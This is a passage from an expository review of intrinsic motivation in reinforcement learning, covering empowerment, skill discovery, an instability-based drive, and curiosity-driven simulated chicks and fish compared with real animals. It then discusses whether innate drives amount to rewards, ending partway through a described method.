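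The brain comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Two patterns account for almost all the brain activity in this experiment, so the activity is fairly easy to match. The prediction-error agent explained about 60 per cent of the variation even though it behaved wrongly. The designers' choices also partly explain the switching. In the first stage, they rewarded the agent for holding its position in the current and then resting, so that the old world model would cover both activities. They penalised effort in both stages. The second stage used no task reward, but the agent's expectations about water came from the first stage, which did.

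### Seeking control

Curiosity is about what an agent can predict, and a drive for control is about what it can bring about. The best-known measure of control is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's action can carry about the situation that follows:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the resulting situation $S'$, or how many bits you learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of situations the agent can reach. A robot that makes two moves on an open grid can end up in nine different squares, so its empowerment is 3.2 bits. In a corner it can reach only six, which lowers its empowerment to 2.6 bits. The random screen adds nothing, since pressing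 the button doesn't determine the colour.

Empowerment is hard to compute in large environments, and it works badly for an agent that doesn't yet know its surroundings. Gruaz and colleagues' agents began by assuming that an untried action could lead anywhere with equal probability. Unknown places therefore seemed uncontrollable, so the agents stayed where they had already been. When the researchers gave them a correct world model, they moved to the room with many exits. Keller suggests that empowerment is better suited to learning basic movements than to exploration.

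Skill discovery rewards an agent for learning behaviours that an observer could tell apart. At the start of each run, the agent receives a random skill number $z$. A second network, $q$, tries to guess the number from the situations the agent reaches, and the agent earns

$$r_t = \log_2 q(z \mid s_t) - \log_2 p(z)$$

With four equally likely skills, the agent earns 1.85 bits if $q$ gives the correct number a probability of 0.9, and nothing if $q$ can only guess. The robot in the flat could learn to visit a different room for each number, but it could earn just as much by parking in a different corner of the same room for each one. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the whole family of methods for rewarding differences between skills whether or not the skills are interesting.

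*URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common benchmark for comparing all these drives. An agent first practises with only an intrinsic reward, then adapts to a task with an external reward. There are 12 tasks across three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged animal and a robot arm. The eight methods tested made progress but did not solve the benchmark.

*Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) found that the best drive depended on the body. Rewards for prediction error or varied experience worked better for the two bodies with legs, while skill discovery, and even random actions, worked better for the arm. The paper attributes the poor results of many earlier agents to keeping the policy they learned in practice rather than a world model. A policy that has learned to satisfy curiosity is not much use for another task,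 but a world model from the same practice still describes how the body moves.

### Standing up without a task

In October 2026, Shah and colleagues reported a drive for control that produces behaviour useful in itself. It rewards the agent for being in states that are unstable but still manageable. A pendulum balanced upright is unstable because aHannah nudge grows until something corrects it, whereas a hanging pendulum settles back. The reward measures how fast small disturbances would grow if the agent stopped reacting to them.

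The full formula uses matrices, but the idea already works with one number. Suppose each step multiplies a small disturbance by $a$, and new noise of size 1 enters at every step. The uncertainty $\Sigma$ about the agent's state and the reward are then

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = 1 + a^2\,\Sigma_t, \qquad r_t = \ln\frac{\Sigma_{t+1}}{\Sigma_t}$$

With $\Sigma$ starting at 1, an unstable state with $a = 2$ keeps earning a reward, while a stable one with $a = 0.5$ soon earns almost nothing:

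| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, $a = 2$ | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Stable, $a = 0.5$ | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Unlike curiosity, this reward doesn't fade as the agent learns, because it depends on the physics of the body and not on the errors of a world model.

The researchers trained four simulated systems with this reward and no task reward: a pole on a cart, pendulums with two and three links, and a "gibbon" with a flat, roughly human-like body. They measured the average height of the tip or head near the end of each episode, with 0 for hanging down and 1 for fully upright:

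| Reward | Cart and pole | Double pendulum | Triple pendulum | Gibbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled instability | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Distinct skills (best skill) | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| State coverage with skills (best skill) | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| State coverage | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Prediction error | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The systems swung themselves up and balanced, although the reward has no term for height. Half of the gibbon's training episodes began near the upright position, which made the task somewhat easier. The other three systems always started from hanging.

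Like curiosity in front of a noisy screen, this drive can reward useless behavior. Without friction in the joints, the agent could earn a high reward by spinning them faster and faster. Shah and colleagues prevented this by adding damping to the triple pendulum and the gibbon, which changes the simulation rather than the drive. Computing the reward also requires exact information about how each small change in the body's state affects its next state. A simulator can supply this, but a real robot would have to learn it from experience.

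Hopping and running did not emerge from the drive alone. For these, the researchers first trained two legged bodies, a hopper and a walker, on controlled instability and then added a reward for moving forwards. They kept the original drive switched on throughout:

| Training reward | Hopper: speed, torso height | Walker: speed, torso height |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed only | 0.77 m/s, 0.33 m | 4.41 m/s, 0.46 m |
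| Instability, then instability and speed | 1.47 m/s, 0.73 m | 4.53 m/s, 1.19 m |
| Full reward written by engineers | 1.04 m/s, 0.79 m | 6.07 m/s, 1.13 m |

With the speed reward alone, both bodies scooted along the ground. Adding the drive kept them upright, so it replaced the posture part of the engineers' reward, but a person still had to specify forward movement. The other intrinsic rewards also led to scooting when combined with the speed reward, but that comparison is less fair because the researchers switched those rewards off once the speed reward began, as the rewards' designers had intended.

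### Does an agent need a curiosity drive at all?

The curious agents described so far all explore because exploring is rewarding in itself, but an agent with some other goal might explore because the information would help it reach that goal. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues for this by analogy with survival. A machine that has to fetch coffee can keep out of the road without fearing death, because it can work out that being hit by a truck would stop it from getting the coffee. It could likewise investigate whatever confuses it until it has an explanation, without valuing knowledge for its own sake. Almost any capable agent would benefit from behaving as curious people do, but that doesn't mean it must have the drive.

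*AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* argues that training will produce curiosity only when curiosity increases reward. For that to happen, the world must contain something worth discovering, and the agent must be able to remember it and live long enough to use it. A kitten has to play because no one can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but an engineer can copy a trained network into every new robot. Robots that pool their experience might even explore best if each one acted on a single hypothesis until it succeeded or failed, in which case the group would learn a great deal without any individual robot seeming curious.

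Experiments support part of this argument. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) found that agents trained only to maximize reward can learn to explore if their tasks share a recurring structure and they have a memory. Yoshida's food-searching agent, which had a memory but no curiosity reward, is a similar case.

The usual reply is that a curiosity drive helps an agent become capable in the first place. A commenter on the same post grants that a superintelligent agent could plan its way into curious behaviour, but asks how it would become superintelligent. A beginner doesn't know enough to judge which information will be useful, and in a game such as *Montezuma's Revenge* it may never reach the first external reward by chance. Curiosity gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

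The reply is convincing for an agent that starts from nothing and learns alone, but weaker for one that starts with a large store of other people's experience. *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* points out that recordings of humans already contain a great deal of exploration. The two positions are compatible if curiosity matters mainly early on. A designer could then reduce the weight $\eta$ to zero once the agent could judge what was worth finding out, but the agent would then investigate only what was relevant to its remaining goals.

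## What do newborn animals and simulated newborns show?

A newly hatched chick has to start learning without using anyone else's experience. Researchers have difficulty finding out which instincts help it because they rarely know what a young animal has already seen. Controlled rearing removes this uncertainty by letting them choose everything the animal sees from its first moment of sight. Its later abilities must then come from its instincts, the experience they chose, or both.

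Chicks suit this method because they can walk and feed themselves on their first day. Justin and Samantha Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and moves each one to its own chamber. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) describes the chamber, which is 66 cm long and 42 cm wide and has a screen at each end. Its walls are plain white and its food troughs are transparent, so the only objects in view are the ones on the screens. The chamber records the chick's behaviour day and night, which gives hundreds of test trials per bird. However, the method controls only vision. A chick still hears and feels things, and its brain is active before it hatches.

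### Imprinting, and the preferences that precede it

Imprinting is a young bird's lasting attachment to a conspicuous moving object that it sees in its first days. On a farm the object is usually the hen, but in the chamber it is whatever the screen shows. The learning period ends after a few days. If one screen then shows the familiar object and the other is blank, chicks spend about 85 per cent of their time near the object. Nobody tells the chick which object is its mother, but the instinct works because, in nature, the first large thing that moves nearby is usually the mother.

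Chicks do, however, follow some things more readily than others. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and two colleagues showed chicks from a dark incubator moving dots that marked the joints of a walking hen. The chicks approached these dots rather than dots that moved randomly or as a rigid block. Dots from a walking cat attracted them just as much, so they seem to prefer anything that moves like an animal with a backbone.

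Chicks also prefer certain shapes. In experiments in the 1980s, chicks with no experience of hens came to prefer a stuffed hen to other objects, mainly because of its head and neck. Damage to one part of the forebrain removes the preference that a chick learns by imprinting but does not remove this one. Morton and Johnson drew on that result when they proposed two separate mechanisms for human babies' interest in faces.

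Some starting preferences are more abstract. In *Predisposed and learned preferences for multipoint visual statistics* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2026), newly hatched chicks preferred horizontal lines and rectangular patterns to random noise, but they didn't prefer textures with a subtler regularity involving three points at a time. Experience could change these preferences, as chicks that had lived with three-point or four-point textures later preferred the noise.

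None of these preferences identifies a hen reliably, but several together might. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* reports a 2026 model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort in which an inexperienced animal reduces false alarms by combining several weak biases. For example, if 20 per cent of things that are not hens have a face-like shape, 20 per cent move like animals, and the two features occur independently, only 4 per cent will have both.

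### Simulated flocks

The Woods' laboratory also builds "digital twins" of such experiments, which are copies of the animal's surroundings in a video-game engine. In them, a simulated animal sees through a camera on its head and learns with a neural network that starts from random values. In most of these experiments, its main reward is curiosity, usually measured as its world model's prediction error.

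Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, put ten simulated birds in a white room 60 metres square. The birds practised for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. Then the researchers stopped all learning and measured how closely the birds kept together:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average distance to the nearest neighbour}}{\text{the same distance for randomly scattered birds}}$$

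The index is about 1 for birds that wander at random and approaches 0 for a tight cluster. The trained birds scored 0.22, compared with about 0.85 for birds that chose their actions at random. The trained birds also stayed together when a change in lighting altered how their companions looked.

A further experiment took place in a fenced field with grass, trees and mountains in view. This time some birds grew up with companions and others grew up alone, and the researchers tested each set of birds as a group:

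| Birds | Index |
|---|---|
| Raised together | 0.40 |
| Acting at random | 0.96 |
| Raised alone | 1.19 |

The birds that had grown up alone largely ignored one another, so the flocking depended on early experience of companions. It also seemed to depend on curiosity, because it disappeared when the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength. However, the birds also received a small penalty for every movement, and the cut made this penalty ten times as large relative to the curiosity reward, so the less curious birds may have failed to flock because they had too little reason to move.

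Lee and colleagues then tested imprinting. Each simulated bird grew up alone with one object that moved at random, then had to choose between that object and another with a different colour or shape. For every object tested, the birds spent significantly more than half their time near the familiar one. In *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), the same researchers report that agents raised together also imprint.

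The agents are rewarded for unpredictable experiences, yet they become attached to something familiar. This happens because the companion or the wandering object is the hardest thing to predict in an empty room, so an agent gets most of its reward by keeping it in view. Over many episodes, the agent develops a habit of finding that object and going to it. The researchers then freeze the network, and the habit remains although the agent no longer receives any reward for it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agents that kept learning would go back to seeking unpredictable experiences.

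The imprinting therefore comes from both curiosity and a deadline for learning. Young birds also have such a deadline, so it is reasonable to build one into the agent. But the deadline is fixed in advance and determines what the agent ends up seeking, so it is as much an instinct as the curiosity is.

### Fish that prefer their own group

The most detailed comparison with real animals uses zebrafish. In *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024) raised 20 simulated fish in a virtual tank and saved their networks at 20 points during training, to compare with 20 days of data on real fish. They did this with four kinds of curiosity reward, and with all four, the simulated fish swam closer together as training went on, as real fish do when they grow up.

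The earlier study of real fish had described their behaviour with a simple rule. When a fish has $N_1$ others on one side and $N_2$ on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + p_s\left(\frac{N_1}{N_1+N_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of time the fish spends responding to others. When it is responding, it turns towards one of them chosen at random. Otherwise it turns left or right with equal probability. In real zebrafish, $p_s$ rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with two fish on its left and one on its right therefore turns left 59 per cent of the time. By the end of training, the simulated fish had a $p_s$ at least as high as that of real adults.

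The simulated fish did not match real fish completely. If all the other fish are on the same side, the rule gives a fixed probability of turning towards them, 77 per cent for an adult, however many there are. Real fish behaved this way, but the simulated fish turned more often towards three fish than towards one. McGraw and colleagues note that a different rule, which other researchers had proposed for sticklebacks, better describes the simulated fish's behaviour. The simulated fish also tended to follow one another in a line, whereas real fish also swam side by side. A probable reason is that real fish have an eye on each side of the head and the simulated ones had a single camera at the front.

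Another experiment tested whether simulated fish prefer the kind they grew up with. Real zebrafish do, whatever their own colouring, and spend about 62 per cent of their time near the familiar kind. McGraw and colleagues raised four orange fish in one virtual cup and four blue fish in another, stopped their networks from learning, and gave each fish a choice between an orange shoal and a blue one. Most spent almost all their time with the familiar colour. When all eight shared a tank, they separated by colour. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference, and cutting the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its usual size generally weakened the preference.

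The preference may have been stronger than in real fish because the simulated fish had nothing else to do. McGraw and colleagues suspect that hunger and other needs would weaken it. Identical training produced quite different individuals. *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2023) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which the eight fish spent an average of 85.9 per cent of their time with their own group. Five spent more than 90 per cent of their time with it, and the other three spent between 55 and 63 per cent.

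### Chicks and machines in the same chamber

The chick experiments gave less encouraging results. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared simulated chicks with real ones from a 2013 experiment. A machine passes the test if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the animal's. For a week, each real chick had seen a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. The researchers raised 312 simulated chicks in virtual copies of the real chicks' chambers, each with one of three curiosity rewards and no external reward.

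They first measured how long each subject stayed near its familiar object when the other screen was blank:

| Subjects | Average share of time near the object |
|---|---|
| Real chicks | 88% |
| Machines rewarded for prediction error | 67% |
| Machines rewarded by random network distillation | 59% |
| Machines rewarded for views unlike earlier ones | 50% |

Every chick imprinted, compared with 37 per cent of the machines. The object's regular motion may partly explain the difference. A world model can learn to predict steady rocking, after which the object gives little reward. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, the object moved at random.

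In the harder test, the chicks and machines had to recognise the object from new angles. One screen showed the familiar object from one of 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. The other showed a different object of the same size and colour, from the angles at which the chick had seen the familiar object all week. In most trials, the wrong object was therefore the closer pixel-by-pixel match to what the chick had seen before. Even so, 87 per cent of the chicks reliably chose the right object. Only 5 per cent of the machines did, and 21 per cent reliably chose the wrong one.

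Pak and colleagues point out that similar networks, trained without labels on images from these chambers, can learn features that identify the object from any angle. The images therefore contained enough information to recognize the object, but the simulated chicks didn't learn to use such features to decide where to go.

### One object on one background

Garimella and colleagues posed a different problem, separating an object from its background. Real chicks had spent five days with one object that turned in front of one background picture. They always saw the two together, so a learner that relied only on which things occur together would have no reason to separate them. The test then showed the familiar object and a new one against familiar and new backgrounds, and from new angles.

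The chicks chose the familiar object well above chance on every combination of backgrounds. None of the artificial agents solved the task. When both objects appeared on the familiar background, or both on new ones, the basic agents chose no better than chance.

This failure is weak evidence about curiosity, because these agents had no curiosity reward. The researchers gave them an "imprinting reward" equal to the share of the agent's view that the object filled, so an agent earned 0.25 when the object filled a quarter of its view. The simulator calculated the reward from the object's location, which makes it closer to an external reward than to an instinct. Nearly all the agents learned to approach the object.

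The reward also helps explain why the agents failed. During training, the object and its background always appeared on the same screen, so an agent earned the same reward whether it headed for the object or the background. The reward therefore didn't discourage agents from relying on the background.

Garimella and colleagues tried several remedies:

- larger visual networks
- a short-term memory
- ten times as much training
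- a filter that passes on only what has changed since the previous frame, much as cells in the retina do
- visual networks already trained on images from the chamber, or on millions of ordinary photographs and videos

None of them worked. Parts of the networks trained on photographs and videos did separate the object from its background, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents' difficulty was discovering which features to use.

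An instinct could help with this. Human babies use movement to pick out objects before they can use colour or shape, and Garimella and colleagues suggest that an innate tendency to group whatever moves together would separate an object from a still background even if the two always appear together. The change filter was a crude attempt at such an instinct. It probably failed in part because, like the mover detector, it needs a still camera, and the agents were moving.

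The agents in this test date from 2024 and had fairly small networks, so newer ones might do better. But a network that has learned about objects from millions of photographs has had far more experience than a newborn chick, so its success wouldn't explain how the chick succeeds with only one object.

### Does the same behaviour mean the same mechanism?

In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, a 2025 essay for the International Congress of Infant Studies, Justin Wood concludes from the successes that the models are blank slates that become social "without an innate social-specific code". McGraw and colleagues argue that animals would not have needed to evolve special mechanisms for social behaviour, because general ones produce it when young animals grow up together. But they say they have shown only that these mechanisms are sufficient, and they allow that other kinds of learning might work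 too.

The simulations refute the claim that flocking requires built-in rules for flocking, since the agents had no instincts specifically about other animals. They don't show that a blank slate is enough, because the agents had a curiosity reward and a time limit on learning, and some also had a penalty for moving.

The simulations don't settle whether real animals also lack one. The simulated fish grouped as tightly as real fish and their attraction grew in a similar way, but they followed a different rule when choosing which way to turn. Different processes in individuals can produce similar group behavior, so a comparison needs tests for which the two explanations predict different results.

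Chicks provide several such tests, and most of them count against curiosity as the whole explanation. At first sight, chicks prefer the dots of a walking hen to randomly moving dots, while an untrained network should have no such preference. A curious agent should lose interest in an object that repeats the same movement every six seconds, but every chick in the experiment imprinted on one. Chicks may stop learning before they get bored, which could explain the imprinting, but not the preference for the walking hen or why brain damage can remove the learned preference and leave the unlearned one.

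The Woods' own laboratory has found knowledge in chicks that experience doesn't easily change. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in a virtual world where no object passed behind another. The chicks still passed tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Other chicks grew up with objects that jumped to a new place while hidden, yet they behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are. A network that learned only by predicting what it saw would have learned to expect the jumps. The chicks could still have learned object permanence inside the egg, and Justin Wood's essay does include the environment before birth.

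Experience also matters a great deal to chicks. The Woods found in earlier work that chicks need to see objects move smoothly to recognise them from new angles. This suggests that chicks learn by linking views that follow closely in time, a general method that works without labels. Most likely, therefore, a few crude preferences bring the chick to the hen, and it then uses a general learning method to learn what she looks like.

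The laboratory now allows for more built-in structure, but places it in the body. *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence* (Wood, 2026), the summary of a talk by Samantha Wood, credits general-purpose networks coupled with "structured, domain-optimized bodies". The fish results fit this view, because having two side-facing eyes rather than one camera probably changed the formation in which the fish learned to swim.

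The curiosity account would face a harder test if the agents had something unpredictable to watch besides each other. In most of these worlds, only companions moved in ways an agent couldn't predict. McGraw and colleagues raised fish in a virtual ocean that also had drifting particles and flickering light, and the fish still grouped. But a stronger distraction, such as a screen of static or a branch in the wind, could attract a curious agent more than its companions did. A real chick prefers things that move like animals, which should keep such distractions from drawing it away.

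## Is an innate drive just a reward under another name?

A chick that approaches anything moving like an animal might be seeking a reward. Its brain might produce a pleasant signal when it sees a walking hen, and the chick might learn to get more of that signal. Or the chick might have a fixed link between seeing such movement and turning towards it, without any reward. The two mechanisms can look the same to an observer. But if every instinct is really a reward, giving a machine instincts only moves its reward from outside the machine to inside it.

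### Drawing the boundary inside the body

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the "agent" in reinforcement learning theory is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, so the "environment" includes the rest of the body. A component called the critic scores what is happening, and in an animal the critic is part of the nervous system. Diagrams usually show reward passing from the environment to the agent, which suggests a trainer handing out treats, but Barto considers this a misreading of the theory.

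On this view, hunger and curiosity count as rewards like any other, because all reward signals arise inside the organism, even when something outside triggers them. A pat on the head becomes a reward signal only through the brain's response. Drinking produces a signal that depends on thirst, and a memory can produce one without any outside event.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) draw the boundary in the same place and build a much broader proposal on it, that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles, they suggest, might lead a capable agent to study the tides, persuade people to help or set up a company.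 If they are right, an innate drive need not resemble the skills it produces.

Silver and colleagues' claim is a conjecture about very powerful learners, and they don't guarantee how fast such learning would be. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that reward maximisation cannot explain knowledge, perception or language, and traces the idea to economic models of selfish man and to radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues also leave room for instincts that aren't rewards. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn, so it must already know how.

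They also concede that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, though they intend their own hypothesis to be stronger than this. One could describe the robot with the bumper as maximising a reward of −1 per collision, and a robot that spins on the spot as maximising its number of turns. Since a reward description is always available, one has to look at the mechanism to tell whether a particular drive is a reward.

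### Learning without a judge

The case against calling an innate drive a reward starts with A. Harry Klopf, a researcher at a US Air Force laboratory. In *A neuronal model of classical conditioning* (1988), he argued that animals mostly learn without evaluative feedback, by which he meant any signal that requires someone in the environment to judge the learner's performance. A signal is nonevaluative if the learner can generate it for itself with a suitable sensor. The robot in the flat therefore gets evaluative feedback from its owner's button, but not from its bumper or battery gauge.

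Klopf's model nerve cell strengthens a connection when a change in its input comes shortly before a change in the cell's output:

$$\Delta w_i(t) = \Delta y(t) \sum_{j=1}^{T} c_j\, \lvert w_i(t-j)\rvert\, \Delta x_i(t-j)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, $y$ is the output, and $c_j$ sets how much a change $j$ steps earlier counts. A step is half a second and $T$ is usually 5. Suppose a bell starts one step before food raises the output by 1. With $w = 0.1$ and $c_1 = 0.5$, the bell's connection grows by 0.05, and the next pairing adds 0.075 because the connection is already stronger. In Klopf's terms, the levels of these signals are drives and changes in the levels are reinforcers, so the cell needs no separate reinforcement signal.

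Klopf and Barto disagree less than they seem to. Klopf ruled out an evaluator in the environment, but he held that animals compute their own reinforcement from changes in their drives, and he compared the cell's fixed connections to "an internal teacher". Hunger that an animal senses and turns into reinforcement is nonevaluative in Klopf's terms and a reward signal in Barto's. Klopf's argument therefore supports a yes only to the weak version of the question, which forbids outside scores. Barto also credits Klopf with a founding idea of reinforcement learning, that organisms try to maximise something rather than merely stay in balance.

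Porr and Wörgötter go further, because their robot has no separate reward signal, even internally. In ISO learning, the reflex is one input among others. They call this arrangement self-referenced, meaning that the robot's actions change what it senses, and so what it learns, without an evaluation step. As a biological precedent, they mention the sea slug *Aplysia*, which learns simple associations although it has no reward system. They accept that reward matters in higher animals and suggest that both kinds of learning may coexist.

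Another objection is that a designer who rewards an agent for reaching a particular state of the world has already decided how the agent should divide up its world. Georgeon and Sakellariou, in *Designing Environment-Agnostic Agents*, attach fixed values to interactions instead of to states, an approach known as interactional motivation. An interaction combines an attempted action with its result, such as moving forward freely or moving forward and bumping into something. Interactions are the agent's only source of information about its surroundings. It learns sequences of interactions, and the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its interactions. If turning is worth −1 and moving forward is worth 5, turning and then moving forward is worth 4, so the agent will turn when that lets it move forward. If turning had a positive value, the agent would learn to spin in place.

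The fixed values in Georgeon and Sakellariou's method work as an internal reward. Standard reinforcement learning already allows the reward to depend on the action and its result as well as on the state, and Georgeon and Sakellariou acknowledge that their method can be seen as learning to maximise a reward function. They say that their agent carries out interactions for their own sake, whereas "reward" suggests acting for an outcome. Their approach also saves the designer from listing the states of the world in advance.

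### Two rules that look alike

Porr and Wörgötter's claim is harder to dismiss, although their rule resembles the best-known method of learning from reward. Temporal-difference learning trains a prediction $v$ of the total reward still to come, and corrects it at each step by comparing it with the next prediction:

$$\Delta \rho_j = \mu\, u_j\,\big(r + \gamma\, v_{\text{next}} - v_{\text{now}}\big)$$

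The ISO learning rule uses the output's rate of change instead, so over one time step it is roughly

$$\Delta \rho_j = \mu\, u_j\,\big(v_{\text{next}} - v_{\text{now}}\big)$$

With no reward and $\gamma = 1$, the two formulas are identical. The terms have different jobs, though:

| Term | Temporal-difference learning | ISO learning |
|---|---|---|
| $u_j$ | A sensor signal | A filtered sensor signal |
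| $v$ | A prediction of future reward | A command to a motor |
| $r$ | A separate reward signal | Absent; the reflex is one of the inputs to $v$ |
| $\gamma$ | The discount on later reward | Absent; the filters set the time span |
| Learning stops when | The prediction matches the reward | The reflex is no longer triggered |

The difference in the last row matters most in practice. Suppose a robot receives −1 for each collision and learns to predict this from a sensor that detects a nearby wall. With a learning rate of 0.5, its prediction goes from 0 to −0.5, −0.75, −0.875 and so on toward −1. The learning is then complete, even if the robot still hits the wall every time. To avoid the wall, it needs a separate process that uses the predictions to choose better actions. In ISO learning, the weight keeps growing as long as the collisions continue. The output is itself a movement, so this growth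 eventually steers the robot away from the wall.

Kolodziejski, Porr and Wörgötter (2008), in *Mathematical properties of neuronal TD-rules and differential Hebbian learning*, warn that many rules of these two kinds look very similar but behave very differently. A companion result shows how little separates them. Kolodziejski, Porr and colleagues, in *On the asymptotic equivalence between differential Hebbian and temporal difference learning*, add one on-off signal $M$ to the reflex learner's rule:

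$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \mu\, u_i\, \frac{dv}{dt}\, M_i$$

The signal $M_i$ acts as a gate. It is 1 for a short time at the end of each state, while that state's input is fading and the next one's is rising, and 0 otherwise. The weight of state $i$ then changes on each visit according to

$$\rho_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\rho_i + \alpha\gamma\,\rho_{i+1}$$

which is the temporal-difference update for a state without a reward of its own. The constant $\alpha$ is $\mu\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is half the drop in $u_i^2$ while the gate is open, and $\gamma$ is $\tau/\kappa$, where $\tau$ measures how far the fading signal overlaps with the rise of the next. If the input fades from 1 to 0, $\kappa$ is 0.5. With $\tau = 0.45$ and $\mu = 0.2$, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the next state's weight is fixed at 1, this state's weight rises from 0 to 0.09 on the first visit and settles at 0.9,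 and the state before it settles at 0.81.

The gate is necessary because the old weight has to leak away a little each time. In plain ISO learning, an input's own rise and fall cancel out, but the gate lets only the fall through, which produces this leak. The reward in this scheme is a connection whose strength the designers fixed in advance, much like the starting weight of a reflex. The exact match holds only for a reward at the end of a sequence, and rewards along the way lead to slightly different values. Still, a single extra signal can determine whether a fixed connection works as a reflex or as a reward in a given circuit.

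### A test for rewards

A test of whether an innate drive is a reward should cover the whole mechanism, because neither a description of the behaviour nor the form of the formula is enough to decide. It seems reasonable to count a drive as a reward only if the learning rule works to increase one number and something in the system represents that number. The first condition excludes learning that depends only on the order of events, and the second excludes scores that only an observer calculates.

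The obstacle-avoiding robot fails both tests. Its learning rule is not designed to reduce collisions, although they do become rarer and an observer could treat that as a reward. The simulated robot that unlearned how to approach food shows the difference. Any count of its meals would have fallen while the rule worked exactly as written, and nothing in the robot recorded the drop as a loss. The real robot does have an internal bumper signal, but the rule uses it as one more input and not as a score.

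In an agent with bodily needs, an innate drive usually does amount to a reward. In the simulated four-legged forager, a program computes the fall in drive at every step, and learning raises the discounted sum of these numbers, so the animal's hunger is a reward under another name. An agent could instead track hunger and thirst separately, using the vector rewards discussed in *Scalar reward is not enough*. It would then have a number to increase for each need, but each number would still be a reward.

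In animals, hunger also has effects that a reward doesn't. Barto describes a 1971 experiment in which rats learned to run along an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than well-fed ones. Another group trained hungry but took the test well fed. These rats immediately ran more slowly, before they could learn that food had become less rewarding, so their lack of hunger must have affected the behaviour directly. The motivational signal in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* has a similar double role in a machine.

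In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield discuss theories in which animals keep track of their current and desired internal states. Such an animal could compute a reward from the gap between these states, but it could also use the gap to plan a meal without learning anything from it. So a need is best thought of as something from which a reward can be computed, and whether an agent computes one depends on its design.

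### Being told what to predict

The model that learned to find hands in videos was given answers to copy, supplied by the mover detector, rather than a rating of something that happened in the world. The two conditions alone would miss this difference if the model's classifier were a neural network. Training would then reduce the mismatch between its answers and the detector's, and that mismatch would count as a reward because it would be a number that a program computes and learning improves.

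Engineers describe this difference using the words "teacher" and "critic". As Barto explains, a teacher tells the learner what it should have done, while a critic only scores what it did. Suppose the robot in the flat turns 5 degrees left to get round a chair. A teacher might tell it that 20 degrees was correct, so it knows to turn 15 degrees further. A critic might give it a score of −3. The robot can't tell from this whether to turn more or less, or even whether −3 is a good score for that chair, so it has to try other angles and compare their scores.

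The test therefore needs a third condition, that the number rates an outcome instead of specifying an answer:

| System | Number that learning improves | What the teaching signal provides |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle-avoiding robot | None | A movement and its timing |
| Line-following robot with a deep network | Squared steering error | The direction and size of the correction |
| Hand classifier, if a neural network | Mismatch with the mover detector | Which patches to call hands |
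| Foraging animal | Discounted sum of falls in drive | How good the last step was |

Only the foraging animal learns from a reward in this sense. The line follower has an internal score, but its reflex supplies the steering direction, as a teacher would. The hand-learning model's gaze component has no score, because it only stores examples and averages the closest matches.

A curious agent uses its prediction error as both a correction and a reward. Its world model learns to reduce the error, using the next observation to correct its prediction. Its policy is rewarded for increasing the error. If the policy were rewarded for reducing it instead, the agent would seek out somewhere predictable, such as a dark cupboard. The world model can't reduce its error this way because it doesn't choose what to observe.

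Silver and colleagues use this gap to argue that prediction cannot be enough for intelligence, since it provides no principle for choosing actions. They are right about a hand classifier, which recognises hands without selecting any action. A reward could fill the gap, but so could a fixed link from the classifier to the robot's wheels that makes it approach hands. A reflex learner could then refine the approach, though it would stop at the first behaviour that keeps its reflex from triggering. Barto compares such a learner to someone looking for a particular website, who stops on finding it, and a reward learner to someone looking for the best wine, who in principle has to keep tasting.

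### An agent that scores its own surprises

Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, describes an agent that seems to need neither a reward nor a list of needs. The environment returns only sensor readings. These can include pain and energy, but no rule marks pain as bad. The agent learns as follows:

1. A world model predicts the readings that will follow an action.
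2. The agent measures how wrong the predictions are over the next $K$ steps.
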